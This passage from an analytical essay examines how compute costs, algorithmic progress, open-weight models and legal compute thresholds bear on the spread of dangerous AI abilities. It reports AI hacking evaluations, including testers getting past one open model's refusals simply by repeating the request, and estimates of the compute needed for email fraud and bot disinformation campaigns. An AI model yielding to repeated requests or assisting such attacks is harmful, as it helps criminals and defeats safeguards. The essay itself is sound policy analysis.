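Here *f*ₕ converts dollars into operations and improves as chips get cheaper, while *f*ₐ converts operations into performance and improves with better algorithms. An improvement in either has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the largest, buys more performance.

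Suppose a model with some dangerous ability costs $1 billion to train today. Chips give twice as many operations per dollar every two years, the rate Pilz and colleagues cite, and better software cuts the compute needed to a third each year. The cost then falls by a factor of 3 × √2, or about 4.2, every year.

| Years from now | Cost of the original ability | Effective compute that $1 billion buys |
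|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 1 |
| 2 | $56 million | 18 |
| 4 | $3.1 million | 324 |
| 6 | $170,000 | 5,800 |

A company with $10 million gets the ability after log 100 ÷ log 4.2 years, or about 3.2 years, and a group with $100,000 gets it after 6.4 years. By the time the $10 million company has the ability, the first developer can buy 100 times as much effective compute as before with the same $1 billion, so it still has a hundredfold lead. It may also have found further dangerous abilities by then. In practice the lead can widen, because the largest developers keep raising their budgets.

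The assumed rate is in line with some past prices. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. But the result is sensitive to the rate of software progress. If that rate were tenfold a year, Ho's best guess, the $10 million company would wait only 1.7 years.

In this example, cheaper chips account for about a quarter of the yearly fall in cost, measured on a logarithmic scale, and software accounts for the rest. With cheaper chips alone, the $10 million company would wait 13 years. Computing power alone therefore explains the second date even less well than the first. Mertens and colleagues' data also support this, since the training compute of the smallest model to reach nearly the same score fell 50-fold.

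The model has exceptions. Where extra performance stops being useful, as in reading handwritten digits, small developers eventually catch up with the leaders. Some dangerous abilities may also need little compute from the start. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. They expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but if one appeared in a specialised model of AlphaFold's size, small developers could gain it almost as soon as the leaders.

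### How far behind open models are

The model also assumes that people can use only the AI systems they train themselves. This is often false, because some developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Those who download one need only enough compute to run it.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, its researchers found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The lag was six months under a stricter rule that required the open model to have the higher estimated score. It was three months in an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025.

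Both figures for 2026 may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, possibly because their developers train more aggressively for tests with public questions. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, and the frontier excludes models that outsiders can't test.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, uses direct tests of hacking to estimate that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the 32-step simulated attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has far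 fewer such simulations than short tasks.

These open models had caught up with the closed models of late 2025 and early 2026, but not with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made a large jump in April. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A later Chinese open model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed those closed models by a wide margin in a joint British and American test, The Decoder reported. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put open models six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. That is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two organisations used different tests, so the figure doesn't show that the gap had widened again.

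A lag of about half a year is much shorter than the worked example implies. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined. If costs fall 4.2-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the budget should reach the same capability about 19 months later. Faster software progress could partly explain the shorter lag, and so could distillation from stronger models. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it. If it left a threefold gap, the lag would be about nine months.

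These models are cheap to run. At advertised prices, one attempt at AISI's simulated attack, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Safeguards did little to stop the open models from being used this way. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking a few more times. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each.

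Defenders therefore have some months between the first date and the second in which they can use the better closed models to find and repair weaknesses, as long as the developers give them access. This works less well where attack is inherently easier than defence. For example, even a very good model of proteins may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped to design.

### Small models and ordinary crime

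Much less capable models can also do harm, and those already run on cheap hardware. Puri measured how quickly the model size needed for a given performance was falling, using more than 5,000 open language models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard. He averaged each model's scores on six tests. For a given date and average score, he took the models that had beaten that score by that date and found the size that separated the smallest quarter from the rest.

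The model size needed to reach an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year, apparently the year to spring 2025. That score was respectable, since the best model on the leaderboard scored only 52%. Size determines how much memory and computation a model needs to run. The finding doesn't show that training compute fell tenfold, because a small model can take a great deal of training. Puri acknowledges that developers may also have trained some models for these particular tests.

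Puri then estimated the compute needed to repeat known crimes and manipulation campaigns with models of under 30 billion parameters. One simulation was based on a 2015 fraud in which criminals posing as employees took more than $46 million from Ubiquiti, a network equipment company. In the simulation, a language model sent about ten emails to each of 1,000 employees. Another simulation copied a network of 13,000 automated Twitter accounts that posted about 65,000 messages around the Brexit referendum. The others covered telephone fraud with cloned voices and the mass production of fake nudes, as with DeepNude.

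Puri measured the operations and memory traffic of each step on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2017. He repeated the calculation for many message counts, message lengths and model sizes, then raised his upper estimates tenfold to allow for work he had left out. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would still have been enough for every campaign.

The Brexit campaign shows how little this is. At the top of Puri's range, a model with 30 billion parameters writes 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each. At two operations per parameter for each token, that takes

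2 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

or slightly more than AlexNet's training took in 2012.

The simulations show that compute requirements would not stop such a campaign, but they don't show that it would work. Puri cautions that nobody has fully proven that models of this size can carry out these campaigns, although he expects they soon will be able to if they can't already. He cites some evidence that they can do parts of the work. In one experiment, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In another, people recognised fake faces from a small image model only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

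Language is also only one part of these crimes. In the fraud simulation, the attacker already controls company email accounts, and gaining that control may be the harder step. And a count of posts doesn't measure how many votes they changed.

Puri doubts that stricter limits on compute would help, because he finds that ordinary uses need more of it than the campaigns do. The heavier uses on his list support him. Training a recommendation system takes 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a limit low enough to stop the Brexit campaign would stop that too. But his finding seems too strong for lighter uses, since he lists a day's transcription for a small call centre at no more than 10¹⁴ FLOP, far below even his lowest estimate for the Brexit campaign.

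### Compute as a legal measure of danger

Governments have used training compute mainly to pick out the largest models. The first such rule was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was lower, at 10²³ FLOP, but that is still about a thousand times the compute used to train AlphaFold. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025.

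The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The count includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Developers of models above this threshold must test them, reduce the risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents, but they can argue that a particular model doesn't pose such a risk.

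California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law places its heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million.

Both laws provide for revision. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU threshold without a new act of parliament. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the law's definitions.

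*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, explains why compute appeals to regulators. It is a number, so developers and regulators can agree on it. Developers can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do, and outsiders can check it afterwards. Using more compute also costs more. A training run above the legal threshold costs millions of dollars, so the duties that apply there don't fall on universities, small companies or hobbyists.

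In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued that compute thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. Her main objection was that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Small models keep outperforming larger, older ones. Better data, post-training and longer reasoning at the time of use can add abilities while adding little to training compute. Scaling laws also predict a model's loss much better than they predict which abilities it will have. She suggested thresholds that adjust as the field changes, and an index combining several measures of risk.

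Later models support several of her claims. The table uses estimates from Epoch AI, which calls its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative. An 8-point gap on Epoch AI's capability index is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability index | Above 10²⁵ (EU) | Above 10²⁶ (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | yes | no |
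| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | yes | yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | yes | no |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 | no | no |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | no | no |

Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points above GPT-4 and about the same as Grok 4, but it is the only one of the three below the European threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's short hacking tasks, is estimated at 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, 3% below the threshold. That gap is well within the estimate's error, and the legal count may include computation that Epoch AI left out. GPT-5, whose reasoning version OpenAI treated as "High" for biological risk, is below the Californian threshold by this estimate. Most of the 2026 Claude models are also below it, if Anthropic's statement about their compute is right.

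Lennart Heim, who helped develop the diffusion model, and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in another 2024 paper. They accepted that training compute is an imperfect measure of risk and argued that regulators should use it only as a first filter. Models above the threshold would be examined more closely, for example with tests for dangerous abilities, and the results would determine which safeguards they need. They considered compute better for this purpose than any other available measure, and wanted regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures over time.

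This works well for harmless models above the threshold, which a closer look can clear at modest cost, but less well for dangerous models below it, which may never get a closer look. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ on other grounds, but someone has to notice the model first. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models but also burden many more developers. According to the law article, over 200 models are above 10²³.

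It is also unclear whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. If better software cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2023 would take about 4 × 10²³ three years later. A regulator concerned with when many people have the ability would have to keep lowering the threshold to catch every model that has it. A regulator concerned with when anyone first has it would try to catch only the most advanced models, and would have to raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. A high threshold suits this second policy much better, because new dangerous abilities will probably appear first at the developers with the most compute, and there are few of those to supervise.

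### What the thresholds imply about the claim

A regulator can choose compute because it is easy to count and known in advance, and both would be true even if it were a poor guide to danger. The choice does assume that, among models built at about the same time, those with more compute tend to be more capable. That correlation could hold even if methods and data also contributed much to making AI dangerous, so these laws are not official support for the view that computing power alone did so.

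The provisions for revising the thresholds count slightly against the compute-only view. If danger depended only on the number of operations, better algorithms would be no reason to change a threshold.

But the thresholds' failures don't show that compute is unimportant either, since even Kimi K2.5 took about 3,000 times as much as AlphaGo Lee.
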